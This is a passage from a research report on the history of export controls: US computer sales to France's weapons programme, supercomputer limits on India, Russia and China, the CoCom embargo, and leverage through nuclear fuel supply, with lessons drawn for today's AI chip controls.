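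Such a rule was hard to apply to the CEA because it did both civilian and military research. *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972* (Amouyal, 1990) reports that the CEA kept acquiring the most powerful computers available for both, and that for many years it was IBM's largest customer outside the United States.

France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, on 24 August 1968. The Soviet Union had taken four years and China less than three. Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil until 1966, blames the defence ministry, which refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research, and the lack of a workable idea. France's designers knew which fuel to use but not how to compress it enough before it heated up. Billaud does not blame a lack of computers, as his laboratory already had an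 IBM Stretch, one of the fastest computers of the early 1960s.

Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, found the answer in April 1967, when he proposed using X-rays from a small fission bomb to crush a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The first of the refused computers reached even the CEA's civilian side only six months later, so France did not need them for the main idea. Later that year, a British physicist's tip helped persuade the French that Carayol's design was right.

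Billaud lost his post during the search and has reason to criticise the officials who removed him. His account also contains some evidence that more computing would have helped. In 1965, the head of the fusion branch wanted all the laboratory's computing power for a new program, and Billaud removed him because this would have stopped other work. Carayol's idea grew out of an unexpected result in a computer simulation. With a faster machine, the team could have run more simulations and might have noticed the effect sooner. But a faster machine would not have changed the fact that nobody at Limeil acted on Carayol's proposal for five months after he wrote it down.

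### President Ford's exception

The ban on computers for the weapons division lasted into the 1970s. In 1974, IBM asked the government whether it should pursue a French order for weapons work, and officials advised against it. But that same year, Henry Kissinger told the French that the United States would view a request for a Control Data 7600 sympathetically. The Defense Department saw no problem either, so the French ordered one.

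The application for an export licence in July 1975 started a dispute inside the government. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, who both advised Kissinger, wrote in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that officials resisted because NSAM 294 and the 1966 compromise still barred the sale. IBM had found out and was protesting that a competitor might get an order IBM had been told not to pursue. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also saw "little basis" for one of the original legal arguments, Fowler's claim that supplying the computer might breach the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests, which forbids helping others to carry them out.

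They recommended approving one advanced computer without naming the manufacturer, which would address IBM's complaint. Kissinger rejected the recommendation at that point. France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had raised the matter in August, according to an editorial note to Schlesinger (1975), *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*. Ford and Kissinger told him the sale might be possible alongside "a foreign policy success". The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) shows that French officials were still asking about it in November.

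By then, the United States was helping the French nuclear force it had tried to slow, so refusing a computer for the warheads no longer made much sense. In June 1975, *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* had authorised help with France's new submarine missile, including its guidance, propellants and resistance to nuclear explosions.

Kissinger changed his advice in May 1976. He wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that a refusal would not prevent France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The French could also improvise by combining several less advanced American computers they already had. He wanted Ford to make an exception but leave NSAM 294 in force, and he hoped this would encourage France to accept tighter rules on its own nuclear exports. Two days after Kissinger signed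 the memo, Ford told Giscard there was still a problem with IBM to sort out, "but I have made the decision", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

This was almost certainly a decision to approve the sale. The published documents do not include the licence or a delivery date. Amouyal's history lists a Control Data 7600 among the CEA's machines, but it ends in 1972, so that machine may be an earlier one for civilian use.

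Control Data introduced the 7600 in 1969, but Ford didn't approve a sale to the French weapons division until 1976, a delay of at least seven years. That year Los Alamos installed the first Cray-1, which was several times faster, so American weapons designers had stayed a generation ahead in hardware. But France also began putting hydrogen bombs on its submarines in 1976. Kissinger's "somewhat" is the only estimate in these documents of the effect on French weapons, and he had reason to play it down because he was arguing for the sale.

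### Did the refusal create a French computer industry?

In July 1966, the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up a national computer industry. By the end of the year, it had created an office to run the plan and a company, CII, to make computers. French accounts often present the plan as a response to the American refusal. The refusal did anger President de Gaulle's government, and if it came in May 1966, the plan followed within two months.

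But the plan was not designed to replace the computers that Washington had refused. Mounier-Kuhn notes that CII was to make medium-sized machines for business and administration, and that plans for a large scientific computer, the P4, remained "very vague". The government was also responding to General Electric's takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and to IBM's dominance of the market. The refusal gave the plan's supporters a good argument, but France would probably have tried to build up its own industry even if Washington had not refused.

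The plan did not make France independent of American machines either. In 1969, France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States, and 32 Control Data machines. In 1976, CII merged with Honeywell Bull, which was partly American-owned.

France did develop a successful supercomputer industry much later, for a different reason. After it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, it had to rely on simulation to check its warheads. CEA's *Tera* recounts that the weapons division bought its 2001 supercomputer from an American manufacturer and could not fix problems itself, because the hardware and software were proprietary. The division then designed its next machines jointly with Bull, partly so that nobody could cut off its access to them. Bull, by then part of the French company Atos, later won 8 percent of the world supercomputer market. However, one of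 the later machines, Tera1000-2, still depended on American processors, made by Intel.

### How much computing does a warhead need?

American officials had the same argument about India, Russia and China as they had about France. Opponents of export controls said bomb designers did not need supercomputers. Scientists at Los Alamos had designed the first bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and China had built a hydrogen bomb in the 1960s with computers much slower than the Stretch at Limeil. Supporters of the controls, such as Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, answered that a fast computer could help a country make smaller, lighter warheads with fewer tests.

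Both arguments are partly right, because how much computing power a designer needs depends on what the designer wants to know. A simulation divides a warhead into small cells and calculates what happens in each one. With 1,000 steps along each side, a one-dimensional simulation has 1,000 cells, a two-dimensional one has a million and a three-dimensional one has a billion. CEA points out that each extra dimension therefore needs about 1,000 times the computing power. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an increase that large takes 15 years. Once the nuclear reactions start, the program must also track neutrons and radiation. With 100 directions and 100 energy levels, it has to calculate 10,000 quantities in every cell.

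A country that cannot test its warheads needs more detailed simulations, and so much more computing, than one that can, because it has no test to show whether a design works. CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) reports that the French programme's computing power grew 20,000-fold between 1996 and 2010. It also calls the results of old tests irreplaceable, since no laboratory experiment can check a simulation of the whole weapon at once. By that reasoning, a supercomputer was more useful to Russia, which had hundreds of past tests, or to China, which had 45, than to India, which had only one before 1998.

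### India, Russia and China

India had shown in 1974 that it could build a nuclear device. In the mid-1980s, it asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP supercomputer. The United States offered a slower, single-processor model for forecasting the monsoon and insisted on safeguards against other uses. India did not get the more powerful Cray it wanted for a research institute in Bangalore.

The Indian government responded by founding a supercomputing centre, C-DAC, in 1988. By 1991, C-DAC had built PARAM, a machine that linked many British-made processors called transputers to work on problems together. It later exported PARAM to Russia and other countries. The refusal led directly to a domestic product, more clearly than in France, although India still relied on imported processors. In May 1998, India tested five nuclear devices, including one it described as a hydrogen bomb. Some outside experts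 doubt that this device worked fully. Politics explains most of the 24-year gap since India's first test, so the effect of the computer controls cannot be isolated.

The limits on the Soviet Union and China were originally part of CoCom's Cold War embargo, which ended in 1994. In 1996, the Clinton administration put Russia, China and India in the same group under new American rules. Military and nuclear buyers in these countries needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

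Russia's weapons laboratories wanted American supercomputers to maintain their warheads without testing. The United States would not license the sales, but the laboratories got machines from Silicon Graphics and IBM in 1996 and 1997. The IBM computer came through a European middleman. A Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. Russia already had thousands of warheads, so even perfect enforcement could only have made them harder to maintain or refine.

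China bought about 600 American high-performance computers between 1996 and 1998, mostly under the easier rule for civilian buyers. A congressional committee worried that some had gone to weapons designers, because American officials had little chance to check how buyers used them. China had also been building its own supercomputers since 1983.

The limits quickly went out of date. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, a limit set at eight times their speed lasts four and a half years. In 1999, Apple advertised its new desktop computer as so powerful that the American government classed it as a weapon. By 2002, the government had raised the limit for countries such as Russia and China to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers. Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several slower ones, as C-DAC had done with PARAM.

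A later decision on China had a more visible effect. In 2015, the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed that China was using the machine and its predecessor for nuclear weapons work. China finished the planned upgrade more than two years late, using its own processors. But in 2016, another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, became the world's fastest. The ban did not create that line of chips, which its designers had started years earlier, but it did give Chinese supercomputing centres a strong reason to stop relying on Intel.

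### Comparing the cases

The table gives the likely effect of each control on weapons, which is often much smaller than its effect on the equipment.

| Target | Goods denied | Likely delay to weapons | Effect on the target's own industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1944–49 | Uranium ore | A year or two at most | Hastened large-scale mining in the Soviet bloc |
| France, 1964–76 | Large computers | None shown | Strengthened the case for the Plan Calcul, which did not replace them |
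| India, 1980s–90s | Supercomputers | None shown | Led directly to PARAM |
| Russia, 1990s | Supercomputers for weapons laboratories | None shown | Little visible effect |
| China, 1990s and 2015 | Supercomputers, then processors | None shown | Encouraged an effort already under way |

Uranium was the only one of these goods essential to building a bomb, and the uranium scheme is the only control with evidence that it delayed a weapon. That evidence is only one scientist's reported remark about a lucky find. Denying computers had less effect because the buyers could use older ones, link several together or run more tests. They also had more time than a country racing for its first bomb, since a state like France already had an arsenal that deterred attack while its designers worked with slower computers.

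Denying computers to a country did not reliably strengthen its industry either. India built its own machine in three years, but France spent heavily on computers for another market and kept buying American ones. This is possibly because India could buy standard processors and connect them, while a French replacement for the Control Data 6600 would have had to match the best engineering in the world.

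These cases are very few and not a random sample. Historians know about the French computers because the American government declassified its memos, while comparable Chinese and Russian records remain mostly secret. A control that slowed a weapons programme might have left no public trace. The targets were also unusually determined, with large scientific establishments and leaders who considered the bomb essential.

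The computer cases most resemble today's chip controls, but they may be a poor guide to how well denial works. Bomb designers needed enough computing to answer particular questions, and until testing stopped, extra speed was mostly a convenience. AI developers keep gaining from more compute, so a shortage of chips should hurt them more than a shortage of fast computers hurt the French.

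## Is the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc a closer precedent?

The embargo that the United States and its allies kept on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 resembles the chip controls more than the nuclear regime does. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, and American officials judged the embargo by how many years Soviet technology lagged. Soviet computing was still three to ten years behind in the 1980s, though the planned economy probably explains more of that gap than the embargo does. China is a harder target because it uses foreign technology better and has more trade it can threaten to restrict in retaliation. But it depends on fewer suppliers, and frontier AI needs far more chips than Soviet weapons did.

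### Protecting lead time

The allies agreed on their lists of banned goods in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They also embargoed China, at first more strictly than the Soviet Union, because China was fighting them in Korea.

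The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report by Pentagon advisers, defines the aim of controls as protecting American "lead time" over the Soviet bloc and China. Lead time is the time by which the follower lags behind the leader. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, stress that the goal was a relative advantage in key areas, not a complete halt to Soviet progress.

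In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno point out that whether the CoCom embargo succeeded depends on whether it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal or to keep the West ahead in advanced military technology. It clearly failed at the first. The West did stay ahead, but the embargo may not be the reason. They add that a country can lag for decades and still be dangerous, as the Soviet Union was.

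### What stayed on the lists

*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that CoCom's early bans covered goods as ordinary as typewriters. Over the following decades, the members narrowed the ban to high technology. By the 1970s, according to the historian Frank Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States was letting Britain sell slower computers to the East but not faster ones.

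Soviet physicists at Serpukhov, who had the world's largest proton accelerator, were among the first to ask for a large Western computer. They wanted a Control Data 6600, which was up to 46 times faster than the biggest Soviet machine. France's civilian nuclear researchers had received the same model in 1967. The historian Mario Daniels recounts, in an article that DAAD (2024) reprinted, that Washington refused in 1970 and also blocked a British computer about a fifth as fast. Washington reconsidered after Britain's prime minister complained. From 1971, the United States allowed the sale of some large computers if Western inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to check how the buyers used them. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986. Washington ended the computer sales in the late 1970s, as relations worsened.

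If the aim of an embargo is to preserve a lead, it makes sense to stop controlling old items. Suppose American factories adopt a process in 1970, and Soviet engineers would master it by 1978 without help. If an American company sells them a complete plant that starts up in 1974, the United States loses four years of lead. If the plant starts up in 1978, the United States loses no lead, and refusing the sale would only cost the company money. Nuclear suppliers cannot reason this way, because an old centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb.

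However, officials did not always drop old items. In the 1980s, the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno blame this partly on Congress, whose members publicised sales that had helped the Soviet army, so officials found it safer to refuse. Presidents also added goods to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the invasion of Afghanistan. According to GAO, after CoCom ended, the Stanford study *Building on the Basics* concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly futile. The Clinton administration adopted that figure in 1996 as its limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China.

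### The Bucy report

The 1976 report is usually named after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. Bucy's group thought officials were focusing on the wrong deals, examining every product sale in detail and leaving little time for deals that taught communist countries to design and manufacture products themselves. A computer becomes outdated, but a country that learns to make computers can go on to make better ones, and the seller can't take the knowledge back.

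The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology in four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Complete factories, joint ventures and licences that came with extensive teaching were highly effective in all four. Selling a product without detailed operating and maintenance information ranked near the bottom, because engineers could rarely work out how to make a product by taking it apart. The task force also wanted tight control of "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

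Bucy's task force distinguished steady improvements from sudden jumps. When a technology improves steadily, a follower narrows the gap even under an embargo, because the leader has to find each step while the follower also learns from ideas that have already spread. Controls can only delay this. After a jump, the task force thought, the leader should withhold every key element. It also thought controls worked best on technologies that were changing quickly.

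These were expert judgements, and the task force called its ranking arbitrary. Many of the experts came from companies such as Intel and Boeing, which stood to gain from freer product sales. But later evidence supports the experts' view of manufacturing. By 1985, the Soviet Union had modelled many of its microprocessors, probably most, on American ones, yet it could make only a tiny fraction as many as the United States.

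The task force wanted CoCom to cut its list drastically. Instead, the task force's emphasis on know-how led the Pentagon to draw up a new list covering fifteen broad areas of technology. Know-how is harder to classify as civilian or military than a finished product, so the new approach widened American controls.

The October 2022 chip rules follow Bucy in restricting tools and American expertise as well as chips. ASML's most advanced lithography machines are keystone equipment in Bucy's sense. Bucy's group also wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets the buyer do. That test supports restricting finished AI chips, because they supply the compute that a developer needs, even though selling a chip teaches the buyer little about making one.

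### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates on which equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

These figures understate the difference because they date each product from its first delivery, even if the factory could make only a few. Non-communist companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Accounting for quantity and quality would have added at least several years to the American lead.

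This weakness in chip manufacturing persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the early 1990s, *High-Performance Computing*, by the American and Russian specialists Goodman, Levin and colleagues, reported that Russian industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors. Western manufacturers were then putting well over a million on a chip.

It is less clear whether the lead was growing or shrinking. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spying and illegal purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and had served on Bucy's task force, put the lead in electronics at only 2–5 years. If Mountain was right, the lead may not have shrunk at all. The Pentagon also had a reason to emphasise the damage, since it wanted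 tighter controls. The CIA expected the lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s.

### The embargo or the economy?

The best evidence that the economy was to blame comes from cases in which the Soviet Union got the technology it wanted. In the 1970s, it bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a type that stored data on magnetically coated wires and could survive radiation. The Japanese company supplied extensive documentation and handed over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976. Bucy's group feared this kind of sale most. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year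 it delivered the plant.

Soviet managers had little reason to try new technology, because changing a process could make them miss a production quota. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done, so they repeated one another's work. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the military, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

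Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was significant. They also point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and the gap did not close in between. This is a fairly weak test, because trade was still restricted during those years. The strict computer embargo lasted until 1971, and Washington then allowed only a few large machines, which came with inspectors.

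Other writers give the embargo more credit. Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, thought it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom essentially worked, despite its leaks. Perle (2002), who had pushed for tighter controls as a Pentagon official under Reagan, recalls Russians at an aircraft plant near Moscow freely telling him how important Western technology had been. If so, withholding it probably hurt the Soviets, but the remark also suggests that their designers got some of it.

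The two causes also reinforced each other. *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. Soviet developers could not use Western components, partly because their own government forbade it, so they built computers from poor Soviet components. The lack of good computers then slowed the design of better chips. The embargo probably added to the gap, but nobody has shown by how much. Free trade would not have closed it, since Soviet industry struggled even when it bought complete factories.

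### Why China is a harder target

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the embargo had nearly ideal conditions and still leaked badly. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, was never more than 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade. The Soviet Union had no leverage over the West comparable to China's. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all supply technology for making chips. It also produces most of the world's supply of several minerals that industry needs. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed H20 sales, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

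China has also been far better than the Soviet Union at turning foreign know-how into its own industries. It now supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. When Washington cut Huawei off from 7-nanometre chips, the company built its 5G base stations with older 28-nanometre ones. Chinese AI companies compete for customers at home and abroad, whereas Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc. China can also recruit engineers from companies such as ASML and TSMC, which the Soviet Union could rarely do.

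Levin and colleagues agree that China absorbs technology better than the Soviet Union did, but they think organisational problems similar to the Soviet Union's are holding back Chinese innovation. Galeev and Sastry give the recent example of Chinese companies and local governments wastefully stockpiling GPUs.

Lind and Mastanduno take China's skill with foreign technology as a reason to expect less from controls. But the same skill means that China loses more whenever a refusal actually keeps technology from it. Denying the Soviet Union the Yerevan plant would have set it back very little, because it could barely run the plant, whereas DeepSeek or Moonshot would make good use of 100,000 more Nvidia chips.

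Lind and Mastanduno were also writing in September 2025, when DeepSeek's success was still recent, and they concluded that China was getting the technology it needed. Their conclusion now looks too strong for AI chips. Huawei produces 1 to 4 percent as much computing power as its American rivals. In 1983, the Soviet Union made 0.1 to 1 percent as many microprocessors as the non-communist world. China's shortfall in output is therefore closer to the Soviet one than its success in solar panels would suggest.

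The chip shortage should also matter more to China than the computer shortage did to the Soviet Union. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few, and that other users, including Soviet allies, would face shortages and delays. Russian specialists told Goodman and colleagues that clever algorithms had made up for slow machines in these projects. Chinese developers have also relied on efficient methods, and their models are only months behind. But frontier AI needs so many chips that a government cannot meet demand by reserving a few machines for its best engineers.

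### Fewer suppliers

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, West Germany, France and Japan each sold the Soviet Union more advanced technology than the United States did. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that a panel of former defence officials, executives and academics concluded in 1987 that strict controls could help only in the "shrinking number of cases" where the United States alone had the technology.

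The United States does not have a monopoly on chip technology either, but it comes much closer to one. Lind and Mastanduno quote the trade specialist Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software. Washington can use this dependence to claim authority over foreign factories, but this gives their owners a reason to find other suppliers. After the United States imposed similar rules on satellites, foreign companies began to avoid American parts, and American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

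A concentrated industry makes it easier to control production, but not to control the finished chips. Goodman and colleagues warned that governments could hardly control microprocessors when factories made them by the hundred thousand and a smuggler could fit hundreds in a suitcase. Nvidia's AI chips are bulkier and much more expensive, but there are now millions of them.

Manufacturing equipment is easier to track because its suppliers can stay involved after delivery, as they did in CoCom's best-known failure. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at Soviet sites until 1984, and they could have withdrawn that help. Washington has tried to use the same kind of dependence against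 China by asking ASML to stop servicing machines it has already sold there.

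## What influence did selling nuclear fuel give the supplier?

Selling reactors and fuel let the United States demand inspections and limit how buyers used what they bought. In the 1970s, the threat of losing that supply helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to stop work towards a bomb. The same threat failed against India, which needed little American fuel and found another supplier. The United States had the most influence while it enriched nearly all the reactor fuel outside the communist bloc. It began to lose that position in 1974, and Russia is now the leading exporter of reactors and enriched uranium.

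### Reactors in return for promises

In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes the offer as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for technology and expertise. Eisenhower also wanted to strengthen American leadership against the Soviet Union. The programme helped create the IAEA, but in some cases it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

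American law still sets out the bargain. The United States must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, with a country before making significant nuclear exports to it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists the nine conditions for these agreements, which mostly date from 1978. A buyer without nuclear weapons must first accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including any it did not buy from America. It then gets its reactor and fuel, often with a cheap American loan. It must guard the material, keep it out of any military programme and ask permission before passing it to another country.

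The buyer's obligations continue after the fuel is spent, and safeguards on the exports never expire. The buyer needs American consent to reprocess the fuel, which would separate the plutonium, or to enrich American uranium further. If it detonates a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand everything back. The conditions also cover material made with American equipment, so they apply to plutonium from an American-supplied reactor even if the uranium came from Australia.

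The limits on enrichment and reprocessing vary by country. Only some countries with American nuclear energy arrangements have agreed not to enrich uranium, though Klyman and Piliero, who count nearly 50 such countries, describe them as having agreed. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, terms that American officials call the "gold standard". Japan has advance permission to reprocess, and South Korea's agreement lets it enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a joint commission approves.

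### Why a reactor needs its supplier

A supplier can hardly take back a reactor, but it can stop sending fuel. The most common type, the light-water reactor, runs on low-enriched uranium and needs about a third of it replaced every 12 to 24 months. The fuel has to fit the reactor. For example, Russian designs use hexagonal bundles of fuel rods, while most Western ones use square bundles. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counts 31 countries that ran nuclear power plants and 12 that made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

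Nuclear fuel costs little compared with the plant that needs it, so a small purchase keeps an expensive investment working. But the low cost makes fuel easy to stockpile. Suppose a reactor refuels every 18 months and its owner keeps one spare load. If the supplier stops deliveries just before a refuelling, the reactor can run for another 18 months, and if they stop just after one, it can run for three years. The owner can use that time to negotiate or find another supplier.

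Dependence can also create a lobby against the bomb inside the buyer's country. According to Miller, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering nuclear weapons after North Korea's 2006 test, because the debate might endanger their plans for reprocessing.

Some reactors avoid this dependence because they run on natural uranium, using heavy water or graphite to sustain the reaction. France chose a graphite design for its early power reactors partly because the design could make weapons plutonium without foreign supplies. The United States preferred its customers to use light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, and in the early 1960s it kept the price of that fuel low to encourage them.

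The low price of American fuel gave the United States influence in Sweden before it had to make any threats. Swedish officials had planned for their energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By 1963, they had concluded that light-water reactors using enriched fuel made more financial sense than their own heavy-water design. Choosing light-water reactors meant buying fuel from the United States and accepting its inspections. Sweden's existing reactors also depended on American heavy water, which Sweden had agreed to use only for peaceful purposes. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason why Sweden gave up pursuing the bomb, though not the only one.

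### How the United States lost its position

Until the early 1970s, three American plants enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist bloc. The government had built them to make weapons material, so it could sell their spare capacity cheaply. Britain and France had small enrichment plants, but neither could replace the United States as a supplier.

In July 1974, two months after India's nuclear test, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts. Utilities had ordered so many reactors that the commission had already promised everything its plants were expected to produce. The government wanted private companies to build the next plant, but Congress never passed the guarantees that investors wanted. Foreign buyers who had accepted American conditions in exchange for reliable fuel could no longer count on getting it.

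Other suppliers were already entering the market. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to enrich uranium for France, its first Western customer. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges together through Urenco. A French-led group, Eurodif, opened a large plant in southern France in 1979.

The closure also made it harder to stop other countries from getting enrichment technology. Brazil had expected to use American fuel in its planned reactors. In June 1975, it signed a deal with West Germany that included reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Brazil had already wanted its own fuel industry, but the closure gave it a good argument for building one. The United States got tighter safeguards on the deal but could not stop it.

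Iran later made a similar argument. It had bought a share in Eurodif under the Shah, but France did not deliver enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

The United States eventually became a large buyer itself. Between 1993 and 2013, it bought reactor fuel that Russia made by diluting 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 bombs by the IAEA's figure of 25 kg per bomb. The last of the three old American enrichment plants closed in 2013. In 2023, American power companies still got about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia.

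### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. To get plutonium, it agreed in 1975 to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company, which it said was for its energy programme. At the time, it was building its first power reactor, made by the American company Westinghouse.

Declassified telegrams show how the United States responded. On 4 March 1975, the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that South Korea could develop a limited nuclear weapons capability within ten years. South Korea joined the NPT the following month but kept the French contract. In December, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Korean officials whether the plant was worth risking American technology, American finance and the wider security partnership. Canada threatened to cancel its own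 sale of a reactor to South Korea. South Korea dropped the French plant in January 1976.

Scholars whom Miller cites think losing American supplies would have devastated South Korea's energy plans and might have stalled its economy after the 1973 oil crisis. But South Korea also relied on some 40,000 American troops to deter an invasion. Sneider's warning covered both, so nobody can tell whether the threat to nuclear supplies would have been enough on its own.

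Taiwan depended even more on American fuel. It imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and had begun building American reactors to replace some of the oil. It had also bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In September 1976, after reports of secret reprocessing, Taiwan promised the United States not to reprocess spent fuel.

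In 1977, the United States demanded an end to all such work and further limits on the research reactor. Taiwanese officials met to decide how to respond. According to an account that Miller quotes, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. By 1985, nuclear plants produced about half.

This is better evidence of fuel's influence than the Korean case, because it records the reason officials gave one another. But the agreement did not end Taiwan's interest in a bomb. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence that weapons work was continuing. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor. The United States could still force Taiwan to comply, but it had needed an informant to learn that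 the work was continuing.

Sokolski lists South Korea, Iran, Brazil and Pakistan among the countries that the United States failed to persuade to stop making nuclear fuel. Miller counts the same cases as partial or complete successes, because the United States either stopped the foreign sale or tightened the safeguards on it. Both can be right about South Korea, which gave up the French plant but still wanted to make its own fuel. In November 2025, President Trump dropped the long-standing American objection to South Korean enrichment, and the two governments have since been negotiating the scope of that enrichment.

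### The dispute over Tarapur

In 1963, the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. India accepted safeguards there but not at the sites where it made plutonium for its 1974 test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear sites within about two years. India refused, saying that Congress could not change an existing contract.

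Successive shipments caused political disputes. In May 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, voted unanimously against sending 38 tons of fuel. President Carter overruled it in June. In September, the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the sale, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it.

Carter wanted to sell India the fuel to keep good relations after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but he also had a nonproliferation reason. India argued that it would no longer be bound by its own promises if the United States broke the contract. It might then reprocess Tarapur's spent fuel, which contained plutonium, without American consent. If the United States stopped supply, it could therefore lose control over fuel it had delivered years earlier.

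In July 1982, President Reagan and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, agreed that France would take over as supplier. The Tarapur safeguards stayed in place, but India did not open its other sites. France supplied Tarapur until 1993, and China and Russia later did the same. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its rules to let its members trade with India, which put its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its weapons programme outside them. Supporters of the American agreement with India had predicted reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

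### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Civilian nuclear trade can help a country build weapons as well as make it dependent on its supplier. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb. Even training scientists or supplying power reactors raised the risk. He argues that civilian help gives a country the people and equipment that make a bomb cheaper, so its leaders are more tempted to build one when they face a threat.

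Miller used a narrower measure, whether a country had a power reactor in operation or under construction, because a country can sign an agreement and never build anything. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without starting a reactor. Miller compared countries year by year between 1954 and 2000 to see when weapons programmes began. He then used other records to see which programmes succeeded and how the United States responded.

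| Miller's measure | With a power reactor working or being built | Without one |
|---|---|---|
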